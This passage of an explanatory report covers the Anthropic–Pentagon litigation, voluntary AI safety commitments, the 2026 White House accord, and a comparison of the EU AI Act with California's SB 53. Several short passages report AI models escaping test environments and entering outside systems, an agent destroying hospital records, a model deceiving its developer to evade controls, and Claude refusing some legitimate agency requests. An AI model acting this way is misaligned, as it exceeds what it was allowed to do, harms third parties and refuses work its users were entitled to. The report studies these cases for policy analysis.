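Judge Rita Lin, of the Northern District of California, temporarily blocked the government's measures on 26 March and ruled against nearly all of them on 27 August. She held that section 3252 concerns covert acts such as hidden malicious code, whereas Anthropic had stated its limits openly in a contract.

The Pentagon had also skipped steps that section 3252 and its own regulations require. Hegseth had to tell Congress which less intrusive measures he had considered, but he discussed none in his six identical letters to congressional committees. Michael, who was negotiating with Anthropic at the time, wrote the risk assessment that was supposed to come from the under secretary for intelligence. He wrote it one business day after Hegseth had announced the result.

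Lin also found that the government had punished Anthropic for its speech. In his memo, Michael had cited the company's "increasingly hostile manner through the press" as one reason the risk had grown. Lin ruled that Anthropic should have had notice and a chance to respond, and that eight agencies had acted unlawfully when they cut off the company on Trump's order. But she left the Pentagon free to stop buying Claude and choose another supplier.

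### The appeals ruling and the dissent

In April, the D.C. Circuit, the appeals court in Washington, refused to suspend the section 4713 designation while it heard the case. It weighed a "relatively contained risk of financial harm" to one company against the prospect of judges managing military procurement in wartime, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. In September the court upheld the designation by two votes to one.

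Judge Gregory Katsas's majority opinion in the D.C. Circuit's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026) relied mainly on the broader definition in section 4713, which covers any person who may "otherwise manipulate" a product so as to "deny" its function. The majority took "manipulate" to mean skilfully arranging or controlling something, and "deny" to mean declining to allow it. Under those meanings, the definition covers a developer that trains its model to refuse certain tasks. The definition "turns on what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it", the court wrote. It added that Claude's restrictions had more than once stopped the model from doing what government users asked.

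Anthropic replied that it could not shut down or alter a model the Pentagon was already using. According to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026), the majority answered that Anthropic shapes each new version through training, and that the Pentagon can't use AI systems that "remain trapped in amber". The majority also accepted that Hegseth could break completely with Anthropic without examining every contractor's use of Claude.

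The majority also ruled against Anthropic on the lack of advance notice, concluding that earlier notice would have made no difference. The Pentagon had sent its supporting documents on 19 March, Anthropic had responded, and Hegseth had refused on 3 June to reconsider.

Judge Karen Henderson dissented. She argued that "manipulate" takes its meaning from the words around it, such as "sabotage" and "maliciously introduce unwanted function", so it covers only subversive and deceptive acts, not a contractor openly enforcing its own terms. She warned that Anthropic's replacement would have to accept the Pentagon's demands or risk being designated too.

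The statute's wording gives the majority some support, since Congress put "maliciously" before only one of the verbs. But the majority's reading seems to have no clear limit. Every leading developer trains its models to refuse some requests, so under this reading almost any of them could count as a risk, and the secretary would decide which ones to exclude. CCIA, a trade association for technology companies that had filed a brief supporting Anthropic, makes a similar complaint in *D.C. Circuit’s Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026).

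The two courts can both be right about the definition of a supply-chain risk, because they were applying different laws. The appeals court said it had "no quarrel" with Lin's reading of section 3252. Their disagreement about free speech is harder to reconcile. The majority held that the Pentagon acted because Anthropic refused a contract term, while Lin thought the refusal alone wouldn't have led to such measures. Hegseth's ultimatum supports the majority's view, since he asked Anthropic to accept a term, not to stop criticising the government. The ban across all agencies and the attempted boycott support Lin's view, because they went far beyond what the Pentagon needed to do to change suppliers, though only Lin was ruling on those wider measures.

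On 13 October Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case, arguing that the ruling gives the defense secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors (quoted in Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label*, 2026). The petition was still pending on 20 November. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, expects the court to grant it, because the court has reversed rulings that favoured the executive in three major cases since 2018.

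One designation of Anthropic was therefore still in force at the start of December 2026. The Pentagon can't buy Claude, and its contractors can't use Claude on Pentagon work. Other agencies can use Claude, and contractors can use it in unrelated work.

### Whether Anthropic was a risk to the Pentagon

The government's underlying worry was about relying on a company that might object to a military operation. In January 2026 an Anthropic executive questioned a contractor about the use of Claude in a sensitive operation abroad, which media reports identified as the capture of Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro. Michael wrote that the episode raised doubts about whether Anthropic would disable its software. Anthropic said there had been a misunderstanding, and Amodei told the Pentagon before the designation that the company did not object to that use.

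Anthropic's attempt to be flexible also seems to have backfired. Michael said that at a meeting in December 2025 the company suggested the Pentagon could call it in real time to ask for an exception to one of its limits. He took this to mean that Anthropic wanted to approve military decisions. A commander in the middle of an operation would have good reason to dislike having to make such a call, even if it were rarely needed.

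In *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling*, Thayer (2026) argues that Lin gave too little weight to the uncertainty created when a critical supplier reserves control over lawful military uses. Thayer works at the America First Policy Institute and filed a brief supporting the Pentagon.

Michael's most alarming claim was that Anthropic could disable Claude or change its behaviour during a military operation. The government offered no evidence for this claim and later stopped relying on it. Anthropic can't access a model once the Pentagon has installed it, and the model doesn't change by itself.

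The worry about new versions is more reasonable. The Pentagon tests each version and decides when to install it, but tests can miss behaviour that appears only in unusual situations. The Pentagon could keep an old version it trusts, but that would put it at a serious disadvantage as other models improved. A model can also refuse legitimate work without anyone intending it. In 2025 the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention found that Claude refused some of its requests because the agency was using the ordinary commercial version. Anthropic worked with the agency to fix this.

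But these worries apply to every developer, and the government conceded that Anthropic's technology was no riskier than any other "black box" model. A supplier that accepts "any lawful use" in its contract can still deliver a model that refuses an order. The Pentagon may get a more agreeable supplier by replacing Anthropic, but it will still depend on a private company's training decisions. To reduce that dependence, it would need several interchangeable suppliers or the ability to train models itself.

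Critics also accused the government of contradicting itself, because Hegseth had threatened to treat Anthropic as essential to national defence and then called it a danger. But a supplier can be a danger because it is essential, as when a hospital has only one source of a vital drug. The contradiction over urgency is stronger. Hegseth said the need was too urgent to give Anthropic notice, yet he let the military keep using Claude for up to six months, and American forces reportedly used it in strikes on Iran within hours of Trump's ban. A gradual phase-out makes sense for software that people depend on, but it also left plenty of time to hear Anthropic's side first.

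### What each side gained and lost

Anthropic lost its place in Pentagon contracts and some business outside them. One partner with a contract worth millions of dollars a year switched to a competitor's model for its work with the Food and Drug Administration, a civilian agency. More than a hundred business customers contacted Anthropic with concerns. The company estimated that the full set of measures would cut its 2026 revenue by several billion dollars.

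Lin's injunction prevented much of that damage, and the government pointed to reports that Anthropic's revenue had continued to grow. But contractors may go further than the law requires. After the appeals ruling, lawyers at Blank Rome advised them to consider whether to stop using Anthropic's products entirely, according to Law360's *What Anthropic Security Ruling Means For Gov't Contractors*. A contractor that uses Claude only for commercial work has to keep that work separate from its military work, and may find it easier to stop using Claude.

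The Pentagon never got Anthropic to change its terms, but it found other suppliers. Several leading developers had reportedly accepted the Pentagon's terms for unclassified work before the deadline, and xAI had accepted them for classified work too. OpenAI announced a classified contract the day after Hegseth's announcement. It said the contract ruled out mass domestic surveillance, autonomous weapons and high-stakes automated decisions. These limits sound at least as strict as Anthropic's two. But Endrias and Rozenshtein noted that the published wording might allow anything lawful, because it tied the limits to existing law and to Pentagon policies that the government can change.

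Anthropic's refusal therefore kept Claude out of uses the company opposed, but did much less to prevent those uses altogether. A developer that refuses alone mostly changes which model the customer buys. It would have more influence if its rivals insisted on the same limits, or if its model were so much better that the customer couldn't easily replace it. Hegseth told Amodei that Claude had "exquisite capabilities", but that the Pentagon had many other vendors to choose from. By April the National Security Agency, part of the Pentagon, had reportedly begun using Anthropic's newer model, Mythos. This suggests that Anthropic was harder to replace than Hegseth had implied.

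The threat to use the Defense Production Act had no visible effect. Rozenshtein had warned that Hegseth didn't need to win in court, because a credible threat might be enough to change Anthropic's behaviour. A threat had worked for Apple against xAI, but xAI could satisfy Apple by changing a product feature. Complying would have been a far greater sacrifice for Anthropic, which would have had to give up limits it considered part of its reason for existing. Anthropic could also expect to challenge an order under the act in court within days, with a reasonable chance of success.

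Hegseth weakened his position further by making conflicting threats to seize Claude and to stop using it. If Claude was important enough to seize, Anthropic had some reason to doubt that he would give it up. It was also unclear whether giving in would have protected the company. The government later told Lin's court that it feared Anthropic might secretly alter its models "regardless of DoW's contractual rights" (the Department of War, the Pentagon's new name for itself). Lin concluded that Anthropic couldn't have avoided the measures just by signing. Hegseth had told Amodei in February that it could, but if Anthropic doubted him, it had little reason to sign.

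The Pentagon made its next threat more believable by carrying out the designation. Other suppliers now know that it will exclude an American company over contract terms, and that the appeals court has allowed it. They also know that Anthropic refused and is still in business. There is little evidence yet of which lesson they have drawn, since several had accepted the Pentagon's terms before it punished anyone. If the full court overturns the designation, the Pentagon could still take its business elsewhere, but would find it much harder to threaten a supplier's work with other military contractors.

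## Voluntary commitments from 2023 to the White House accord of 2026

The Pentagon used threats to try to change Anthropic's terms of use. The White House has more often asked AI companies for public promises, first in July 2023 and most recently on 29 September 2026, when the leaders of six companies signed an accord on safety controls and outside audits. A government can get a promise much faster than it can pass a law, because it needs only the companies' consent. But there is no penalty for breaking these promises, so companies need some other reason to keep them.

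### How a promise without a penalty can work

A company that makes a public promise gives customers, employees and journalists a standard to hold it to. If it breaks the promise and people find out, it may lose sales or staff. Anyone can check whether a company has published the test results it promised, but it is much harder for outsiders to check whether it is protecting a model's weights from theft.

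The threat of law can also make a promise worth keeping. Suppose a company expects a law that would cost it *L*, and thinks keeping its promise would lower the probability of that law from *p*₀ to *p*₁. Keeping the promise is worthwhile if (*p*₀ − *p*₁) × *L* is greater than the cost of keeping it. However, every company, including those that did nothing, benefits if the law never passes, so each has some reason to leave the effort to the others. The threat is also weaker when a government has already said it doesn't want to legislate.

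A common standard can make it easier for competing companies to invest in safety. A developer that spends two months testing a model may lose customers to a rival that skips the tests. If all the leading developers test for two months, none of them is at a disadvantage. But each could still gain by cutting its own tests short, so they need a way to verify that the others are testing fully.

Promises can also create legal risk. US law forbids companies to deceive consumers, and the Federal Trade Commission has brought dozens of cases against firms that falsely claimed to take part in voluntary privacy schemes. Investors can sue over false statements too. A company that falsely says it has hired an auditor is clearly at legal risk. But a court would struggle to decide whether a company's controls are "robust", which gives company lawyers a reason to prefer vague wording.

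### The promises of 2023 and 2024

Seven companies, including OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, made eight commitments to the Biden White House in July 2023. Eight more companies joined that September, and Apple joined in July 2024. They promised to test models for dangers, share information about risks, protect unreleased model weights and reward outsiders who report flaws. They also promised to help people identify AI-generated audio and images, report publicly on what their models can do, study risks to society, and use AI on problems such as climate change and cancer.

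The July commitments covered only models more powerful than GPT-4 and the others already released, so a company could keep them without doing anything about the models people were using at the time. They were due to last until regulation on the same issues took effect. In October, Biden's reporting order made part of them compulsory. Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025) point out in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* that Trump revoked the order in 2025 but left the voluntary commitments alone.

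In May 2024, at a summit in Seoul, sixteen companies from North America, Europe, Asia and the Middle East made a more specific promise, and four others joined later. Each would publish a safety framework, a policy specifying which capabilities trigger which safeguards, before the next summit in Paris in February 2025. They also promised not to develop or deploy a model if they couldn't keep its risks below the limits they had set.

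Anthropic, OpenAI and Google had published frameworks before the Seoul summit, Google only days before. The Korean company Naver and the American start-up Magic followed that summer. Meta, Microsoft, Amazon and several others published theirs in February 2025, within days of the Paris summit. xAI produced only a draft, which applied to future models. It promised a final version within three months but took six. In March 2025 METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, listed twelve companies with published frameworks. Eight of the twenty signatories, including Mistral in France and Zhipu in China, were not on the list.

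The rush to publish frameworks in February 2025 is good evidence that the Seoul promise changed what some companies did. Meta and Amazon had gone without a framework for years, then published one just as the deadline arrived. Companies had promised a specific document by a specific date, so anyone could see who had missed it. But this is evidence only about publication, since a company can publish a framework with limits so high or so vague that they never affect a release.

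### How well companies kept the 2023 promises

Wang and colleagues tested the 2023 commitments more thoroughly. They divided the eight commitments into 30 indicators, each taken word for word from the text, and checked all sixteen companies against each one. A company scored 1 if its own public documents, up to the end of 2024, showed that it had done what the indicator required, and 0 otherwise. Leaks, press reports and outside analysis did not count.

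The average score was 53%. OpenAI came top with 83%, followed by Anthropic (80%), Google (77%) and Microsoft (73%). Amazon and Meta each scored 67%, Nvidia 50%, and Apple came last with 13%. The seven companies that signed in July 2023 averaged 69%, compared with 45% for the eight that signed in September. Both groups had more than fifteen months to act, so Wang and colleagues suspect that the commitments suited the first group's business better.

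The results for individual promises are more revealing.

| Promise | Companies with public evidence of keeping it (of 16) |
|---|---|
| Report what models can do | 16 |
| Report uses for which models are unsuitable | 15 |
| Share information with other companies | 9 |
| Share information with the government | 2 |
| Test for every type of risk named in the commitments | 2 |
| Empower trust and safety teams | 2 |
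| Run a programme to detect insider threats | 1 |
| Support efforts to help citizens understand AI | 0 |

Every company reported what its models could do, which also serves to advertise them. Few showed that they had taken steps that cost money, gave staff power to interfere with a launch or gave information to officials. Of the eight commitments, protecting model weights had the lowest average score, at 17%, and eleven companies scored zero on it. Rewarding outsiders who report flaws had the second lowest, at 34%. Labelling AI-generated audio and images had the highest, at 92%, but half the companies got full marks only because they made no models of that kind.

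A company that scored zero may still have kept its promise. Only one of the eight commitments required public reporting, and a company may have good reasons to keep its defences against theft secret. Some commitments also made little sense for some signatories, such as protecting model weights at a company that hardly develops models. The scores can also be too generous. Meta got a point for protecting children because it works with child-safety organisations, although encryption on its platforms hides some abuse. Since Wang and colleagues used only what companies published about themselves, they couldn't detect false claims.

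The scoring also involved much judgement. Two researchers separately scored each of the 480 pairs of company and indicator, agreed on 75.6% of them, and settled the rest by discussion with their co-authors. Had they each given out the same share of points at random, they would have agreed about half the time. They attribute much of their disagreement to the vague wording of the commitments. Small differences between companies therefore mean little, but the gap between the top and bottom of the ranking is too large to be explained by disagreements over scoring.

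The study cannot show what effect the commitments had, because it has no scores from before July 2023. OpenAI and Anthropic were already testing their models for dangers by then, so they would have earned some of their points without the commitments. Wang and colleagues recommend that companies report what they have done about each part of a promise, for instance six months after making it, and whether they would have done the same without the promise.

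### The accord of 29 September 2026

The White House Accord on Super Intelligence followed a series of alarming incidents. Anthropic had reported four cases in which Claude models got onto the internet from test environments and entered other organisations' systems without permission (Mascellino, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, 2026). OpenAI and Meta had also disclosed incidents in which models reached beyond their tests, and Anthropic's Dario Amodei was calling for slower development. The accord's name reflects an order Trump signed the same day to replace the term "artificial intelligence" in government use (White House, *Fact Sheet*, 2026).

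*How Zuckerberg shaped Trump’s AI industry pledge* (Gold, 2026) attributes the idea to Mark Zuckerberg, the head of Meta. He had discussed it with House Speaker Mike Johnson at a state dinner the week before, and then spoke to Jensen Huang of Nvidia and sent round a draft. *‘This is a start’: Zuckerberg drafted the Trump AI accord* (Stan, 2026) reports that Huang and administration officials helped shape the text before a White House lunch on 29 September, where the executives agreed to it.

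Six companies signed the accord: Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, Nvidia and xAI. Some counts can reach seven because Trump also signed, and some lists name SpaceX, which now owns xAI, in xAI's place. Satya Nadella of Microsoft and Jeff Bezos of Amazon attended the lunch, but neither company signed. Both companies had made the 2023 commitments, and they are the two largest cloud providers.

Webindia123's *Trump-Tech czars sign "morally binding" accord on super intelligence* (2026) gives most of the text. Each company promises "four layers of controls and audits":

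1. Internal controls monitor what models can do and whether they behave as intended, during both training and deployment. They cover areas such as cybersecurity and biological and chemical threats, and are meant to stop models from hacking or entering other systems in unintended ways.
2. An internal team makes sure that the controls work and that the company fixes any problems.
3. An independent external auditor or evaluator assesses whether the controls work.
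4. An independent committee of the board of directors receives reports from the staff who run the controls and from the auditors, and makes sure that the company fixes what they find.

The companies also agreed to meet regularly to develop safety standards as models improve. They accepted that it may eventually make sense to put the four layers into law, and said they would carry them out either way.

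Companies already use a similar structure to prevent accounting fraud. It separates the people who run a control from those who check it, and gives the checkers a route to the board that doesn't pass through the chief executive. That would have been useful at OpenAI if a New York Times report published on the day of the accord is right. According to the summary of the report in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026), executives brushed aside internal safety warnings months before the company's models began hacking outside systems.

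### The first deadlines

The September text had no dates. Within a week, Trump announced a task force called the Super Intelligence Force, led by Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence (Carter (2026), *Trump announces 'Super Intelligence Force' led by DNI Jay Clayton*). On 3 December the task force met the six companies and agreed on the following deadlines (Stan (2026), *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*).

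| What each company will do | Deadline |
|---|---|
| Set up a team of its own staff to watch over the safety of its models | 31 December 2026 |
| Engage an outside auditor | 31 December 2026 |
| Announce how and when it will introduce technical controls | 31 December 2026 |
| Adopt a minimum standard of its own for the controls | 31 January 2027 |
| Try to convene a committee of independent directors to check that it is keeping to the accord | 31 January 2027 |

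These dates are an improvement because outsiders can see whether a company has missed one, as they could after Seoul. But the auditors have no deadline for finishing their work. The promise about the board committee is also weaker than the others. The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* quotes the White House as saying only that companies "will aim to" hold the meeting.

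The order of the deadlines could also cause trouble, because companies have to hire an auditor a month before they must have any standards for it to audit against. An experienced auditor could use that month to point out gaps, but if it helps write the standards, it will later be judging its own work.

Clayton is suited to the job because he used to run the Securities and Exchange Commission, which oversees company reporting. The choice of vice-chairs is more awkward for Anthropic, since one of them, Emil Michael, is the Pentagon official who wrote the case for excluding the company from military work. This gives Anthropic a reason, unrelated to the accord's wording, to cooperate with the task force.

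### Who sets the standard, sees the audit and can stop a release

For now, each company sets its own standard. The January deadline is for "minimum internal standards", and the accord doesn't specify how strict they must be. The companies' regular meetings could produce a common standard, but the companies would be writing their own rules, and the most reluctant one could hold the others back. An auditor can report only whether the controls meet the standard it is given. If a company's standard doesn't cover models that only its own staff use, for example, a clean audit provides no information about those models.

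Audit reports go to the board committee, and the companies haven't promised to show them to the public, the government or one another, although the accord says the four layers will give customers and the public confidence. This repeats the main weakness that Wang and colleagues found in the 2023 commitments. It also makes the accord less useful as a common standard among rivals, since Google can't see whether OpenAI's auditor found any problems.

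The accord gives nobody outside a company the power to stop a release. The committee has to make sure that problems are fixed, but the accord doesn't require the company to hold back a model until they are. Directors can usually overrule a chief executive, though this is harder at Meta, where Zuckerberg holds a majority of the votes and could replace them. Companies can also choose to stop a release themselves. OpenAI halted the rollout of a new model over safety concerns on 28 September, the day before it signed the accord.

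The accord also leaves the choice of auditor open. Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, complains that it doesn't define who may carry out an assessment, what independence means or how to handle conflicts of interest. Two companies could both keep the promise with audits of very different quality. An auditor could agree to look at only a few risks, or assess controls it had helped to design. Desai wants minimum qualifications for assessors, disclosure of their business ties, and reports that list what the assessment left out.

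Desai runs Schellman, which sells accredited AI assurance, so stricter requirements for auditors would probably bring it business. But the history of financial auditing supports her. In 2000, the energy company Enron paid its auditor, Arthur Andersen, more for consulting and other services than for the audit. Enron collapsed the next year after hiding its debts. Congress then barred auditors from selling many other services to companies they audit, and created a body to inspect auditors. The accord includes no similar restriction or inspection body.

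Her suggestion of accreditation deserves more caution. An accredited firm may know how to check whether staff followed a procedure but not how to test whether a model can design a pathogen. Desai accepts that an audit needs both kinds of expertise. In the short term, requiring accreditation could exclude small research groups that know most about testing frontier models.

### Agreement or regulation

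Trump presents the accord as proof that the industry can govern itself. He told reporters that he was seeing "tremendous self-policing" and called the accord "morally binding" (Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard, 2026, *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development*). He says that the United States is leading a race with China in which there is no second place, and that he won't stifle a technology he expects to be bigger than the industrial revolution. His adviser David Sacks said the companies were "accepting responsibility" for safety. Zuckerberg and Amodei said the accord was only a start.

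Speed is a better argument for voluntary agreement than any of these. The companies signed a text about a week after a conversation at dinner, and had deadlines nine weeks later. Biden's reporting order, by contrast, still had no permanent rule behind it after almost fifteen months. Companies can also revise a voluntary standard whenever testing methods improve, and they have no reason to challenge it in court.

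Critics reply that the companies gave up little. Rugaber and colleagues note that the companies were already taking some of the steps or had promised to. Robin Jia, a computer scientist at the University of Southern California, questions relying so heavily on self-policing after the recent hacking incidents, and expects such incidents to have greater consequences as models improve. Alex Pascal, director of the Berkman Klein Center for Internet and Society, thinks only legal liability, regulation and a change in the race between developers will reduce the risks.

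Pascal's point about the race is the hardest to answer. The accord gives a company better information about its own models but doesn't change its reasons to release them quickly. A company is most likely to ignore an auditor's warning when a rival is about to launch. A law could require everyone to wait, including Microsoft, Amazon and any new developer that never signed.

Trump has also weakened the accord by promising not to restrict AI. Companies keep voluntary promises partly to avoid regulation, so a president who rules it out loses much of his influence over them. His promise may have helped persuade the six companies to sign, but it makes thorough audits of all six harder to get. A later government could still regulate them, officials can withhold contracts, and the European Union and California have binding laws.

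The accord could still be a useful step towards regulation. If all six companies have auditors and board committees by 2028, Congress could require the same of other companies without inventing a system, and the six could hardly say the requirements were impossible to meet. But they could also cite the accord as a reason why no law is needed. The outcome will depend a lot on whether the auditors find problems and whether their findings become public.

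### What would show in 2027 that the accord had changed anything

Announcements in January that companies have met the deadlines will be weak evidence that the accord changed what they do. Some of them had safety teams, outside testers and board committees before September, and could meet much of the accord by renaming them. It would be stronger evidence if Nvidia or SpaceX set up something they had lacked, with a named auditor and a published account of what the auditor may examine.

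The best evidence that the accord had influenced a company would be a decision against its short-term interests, such as delaying a model, restricting who can use it or rebuilding its test environments because an auditor had found a fault. To credit the accord, outsiders would need to know when the auditor reported the fault and what the company had already planned to do. Few companies will volunteer such details, so they are more likely to come from court cases, staff or filings to investors.

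Microsoft and Amazon, which did not sign the accord, offer a rough comparison. If the six signatories bring in outside auditors in 2027 and these two don't, the accord probably made a difference. If all eight do, customer demand or binding law is a more likely explanation. The comparison is imperfect because Microsoft and Amazon may have declined to sign for reasons that also affect how they handle safety, and because they could copy the signatories to avoid looking worse.

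The number of reported incidents will be a poor guide. Better monitoring should catch more cases of models entering systems they shouldn't, so a company that takes the accord seriously may report more at first. A company that reports none may have safe models or may not be looking for incidents. Details of each incident would be more useful, especially how long the model was active before anyone noticed and whether the same fault had happened before.

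## Binding law in the EU and California

The White House accord has no penalties, but the companies that signed it must also obey laws with penalties. The most important are the European Union's AI Act and California's Senate Bill 53 (SB 53). The EU controls access to a market of about 450 million people, and the AI Act covers any developer, wherever it is based, that offers a model there. California is home to most of the leading American developers, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta.

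Neither the EU nor California has complete power over AI developers. A developer that dislikes the EU's terms can keep a model out of Europe and sell it everywhere else. Leaving California would be much harder, because so many of the developers' researchers live there. But the state depends on these companies for jobs and taxes, which gives the companies influence over its politicians.

### The EU's rules for models

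The AI Act, which became law in 2024, has two tiers of duties for providers of general-purpose models. The European Commission's *General Purpose AI Models in the AI Act* (2024) describes both tiers. Every provider must document how its model works, give information to businesses that build on it, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training content. Providers of models that pose "systemic risk" must also notify the Commission, test their models, reduce the risks, report serious incidents and protect the models from theft and attack. These duties have applied to new models since August 2025.

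The *EU AI Act* presumes that a model poses systemic risk if training it took more than 10²⁵ operations. The provider can contest this classification, and the Commission can extend it to a model below the threshold that it considers just as powerful. California's threshold is ten times higher, at 10²⁶ operations.

Some well-known models fall between the two thresholds, or below both. Training compute is roughly 6 × parameters × tokens, where tokens are the words or parts of words in the training data. Meta trained its largest Llama 3.1 model, which has 405 billion parameters, on about 15.6 trillion tokens. That took about 3.8 × 10²⁵ operations, nearly four times the EU's threshold but well under California's. DeepSeek's V3 took about 3.3 × 10²⁴, which is below both. Developers keep finding ways to get more capability from less computing, so the Commission's power to add models is valuable.

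The Act's duties are broad, so the Commission had independent experts draft a Code of Practice, published in July 2025, that explains how to meet them. It has chapters on transparency, copyright, and safety and security. The safety and security chapter applies only to models with systemic risk and requires a safety framework much like the ones companies promised in Seoul. Signing is voluntary, but the Act lets companies rely on such codes to demonstrate compliance (Mishcon de Reya, *Article 55*). A company that doesn't sign must show compliance another way.

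The first 26 signatories of the code included OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Amazon and France's Mistral, but no leading Chinese developer. xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security. Meta refused to sign, arguing that the code created legal uncertainty and went beyond the Act. Meta still has the same duties under the Act but gave up a clear route to complying with them.

### What the Digital Omnibus delayed

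In July 2025 more than 40 European companies, including Airbus, ASML and Mistral, asked the Commission to pause important parts of the Act for two years. They got some of what they wanted in the Digital Omnibus, a package of amendments that became law in 2026. Gao (2026) gives the new dates in the Chinese business outlet Yicai.

| Rules | Effect of the Omnibus |
|---|---|
| Stand-alone high-risk systems, such as those used in hiring | Delayed to 2 December 2027 |
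| High-risk AI built into regulated products | Delayed to 2 August 2028 |
| Machine-readable marks on AI-generated content | Delayed to 2 December 2026 for systems already on the market |
| Ban on AI that makes sexual images of people without consent, or child abuse material | Added, from 2 December 2026 |
| Duties on general-purpose models | No delay |
| The Commission's powers over model providers | No delay; in force since 2 August 2026 |

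The delays mostly help companies that use AI in sensitive areas or put it into products. They do little for frontier developers, which already have to answer to the Commission. National governments are also behind, and by March 2026 only eight of the 27 member states had told the Commission their contact point for market surveillance. This matters less for frontier models, because the Commission itself enforces the rules for those models.

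### From SB 1047 to SB 53

California's first attempt was much more ambitious than the law it eventually passed. State Senator Scott Wiener introduced SB 1047 in February 2024. In its final form, the bill would have made developers take reasonable care to prevent catastrophes, hire an outside auditor every year and keep the ability to shut a model down. Eight members of Congress from California wrote to Governor Gavin Newsom calling the concerns behind the bill "hypothetical", according to the San Francisco news site Mission Local. OpenAI, Google and Meta also opposed it.

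Newsom vetoed the bill in September 2024. The law firm Mintz (2025) attributes the veto to worries about the bill's broad scope, strict enforcement and "kill switch". Newsom also objected that it covered only the largest and most expensive models, although smaller ones could be just as dangerous. The release of DeepSeek's V3 soon supported this objection, but SB 53, which Newsom signed, has the same weakness.

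After the veto, Newsom set up a group of experts, whose *California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) recommended a "trust but verify" approach. Wiener rewrote SB 53 around the report in July 2025, then narrowed the bill that September in response to opponents. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's analysis for legislators, *SB 53* (2025), lists what the September changes removed.

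| | SB 1047, vetoed in 2024 | SB 53 before the last cuts | SB 53 as signed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Outside audits | Every year from 2026 | From 2030 | None |
| Ability to shut a model down | Required | Not required | Not required |
| Revenue above which the main duties apply | None; the test was the cost of training | $100 million | $500 million |
| Incidents to report | Any that clearly raised the risk of catastrophe, within 72 hours | Some that had harmed nobody | Mostly those that cause death or injury, within 15 days |
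| Whistleblower protection for contractors | Yes | Yes | No |
| Maximum penalty | 10% of the cost of the computing used in training, or 30% for repeat violations | $10 million | $1 million |

After the cuts, two industry groups, the Silicon Valley Leadership Group and the Chamber of Progress, still opposed the bill, while Anthropic supported it. But the cuts made a law possible, and Newsom signed it on 29 September 2025.

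Because of the lobbying, a developer has to report a theft of its model's weights only if the theft leads to death or injury (Winshell 2025, *California's AI Safety Law Beats New York's to Finish Line*). This is particularly strange because a state emergency office would want to know about the theft before anyone was hurt.

The main duty left in SB 53 is to publish a safety framework and follow it. The framework has to cover ten subjects, including how the company tests for catastrophic risks, uses outside assessors and manages models that only its own staff use. The law sets no minimum standard for any of them, but it bars large developers from breaking their own frameworks, so they now face penalties for breaking promises that were once voluntary. However, a company can reduce its legal risk by promising less. It has to publish a reason for any significant change, so outsiders can at least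 see what it has weakened.

### How the two laws compare

The details for California come from the text of the law, the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025).

| | EU AI Act | California's SB 53 |
|---|---|---|
| Who it covers | Providers of general-purpose models in the EU, with extra duties for systemic risk | Developers of frontier models, with most duties only for those with revenue above $500 million |
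| Compute threshold | More than 10²⁵ operations for systemic risk | More than 10²⁶ operations |
| Main duties | Test models, reduce risks, report serious incidents, secure models | Publish and follow a safety framework, report on each new model, report critical incidents, protect whistleblowers |
| Who enforces it | The Commission's AI Office | The Attorney General; the Office of Emergency Services receives reports |
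| Powers | Demand documents, evaluate models, require changes, restrict or recall a model | Sue for a civil penalty |
| Maximum penalty | 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | $1 million per violation |

The EU law is stronger in almost every row of the table. SB 53's one advantage is that it makes companies publish much of what the EU only requires them to show officials. Journalists, researchers and rivals can compare a company's published framework with what the company does. California also gets confidential summaries, normally every three months, of the risks from models that a company uses internally.

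The penalty clause in SB 53 also has a gap. All frontier developers have to report critical incidents, but the clause mentions only large developers. A start-up with a frontier model and revenue of $400 million would have to report but would face no fine under this law for failing to do so.

### A worked example

Suppose a developer with annual revenue of $20 billion sells a model that exceeds both thresholds. A customer uses it as an agent to maintain software. The agent breaks into the network of a hospital in Lyon and permanently destroys records. The hospital has to close for a week, but no patient is hurt.

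In the EU, the developer must report a serious incident to the AI Office, and to national authorities where appropriate, "without undue delay". Serious incidents include deaths, serious harm to health or property, and lasting disruption of critical infrastructure such as hospitals. The Code of Practice sets the reporting deadline in days, counted from when the developer learns that its model was involved.

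In California, the developer probably doesn't have to report anything. SB 53 counts only four kinds of event as a critical safety incident:

- someone steals, alters or gains unauthorised access to a model's weights, and this leads to death or bodily injury;
- a catastrophic risk comes about, meaning more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion of damage;
- the developer loses control of a model, and this causes death or bodily injury;
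- a model deceives its developer to get round its controls, outside a test meant to provoke this, in a way that shows a materially higher risk of catastrophe.

Small changes to the story change the answer.

| What happens | First report in the EU, under the Code | Report in California |
|---|---|---|
| The hospital loses its records and nobody is hurt | Within 2 days | None |
| A patient also dies | Within 2 days for the disruption, 10 for the death | Within 15 days, if the developer had lost control of the model |
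| A patient dies and others are in imminent danger | The same | Within 24 hours, to the police or another suitable authority |
| Thieves steal the model's weights and nobody is hurt | Within 5 days | None |

If the developer doesn't report the incident, the EU could fine it up to 3% of its turnover, or $600 million, about eleven days' revenue. California could fine it at most $1 million, which the developer earns every 26 minutes. A company that expected a report to cost it one big customer would save money by hiding the incident and paying California's fine, unless it feared the scandal more than losing the customer. The Commission has to keep its fine proportionate, but even a tenth of the EU maximum would be 60 times California's limit.

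### The Hugging Face hack

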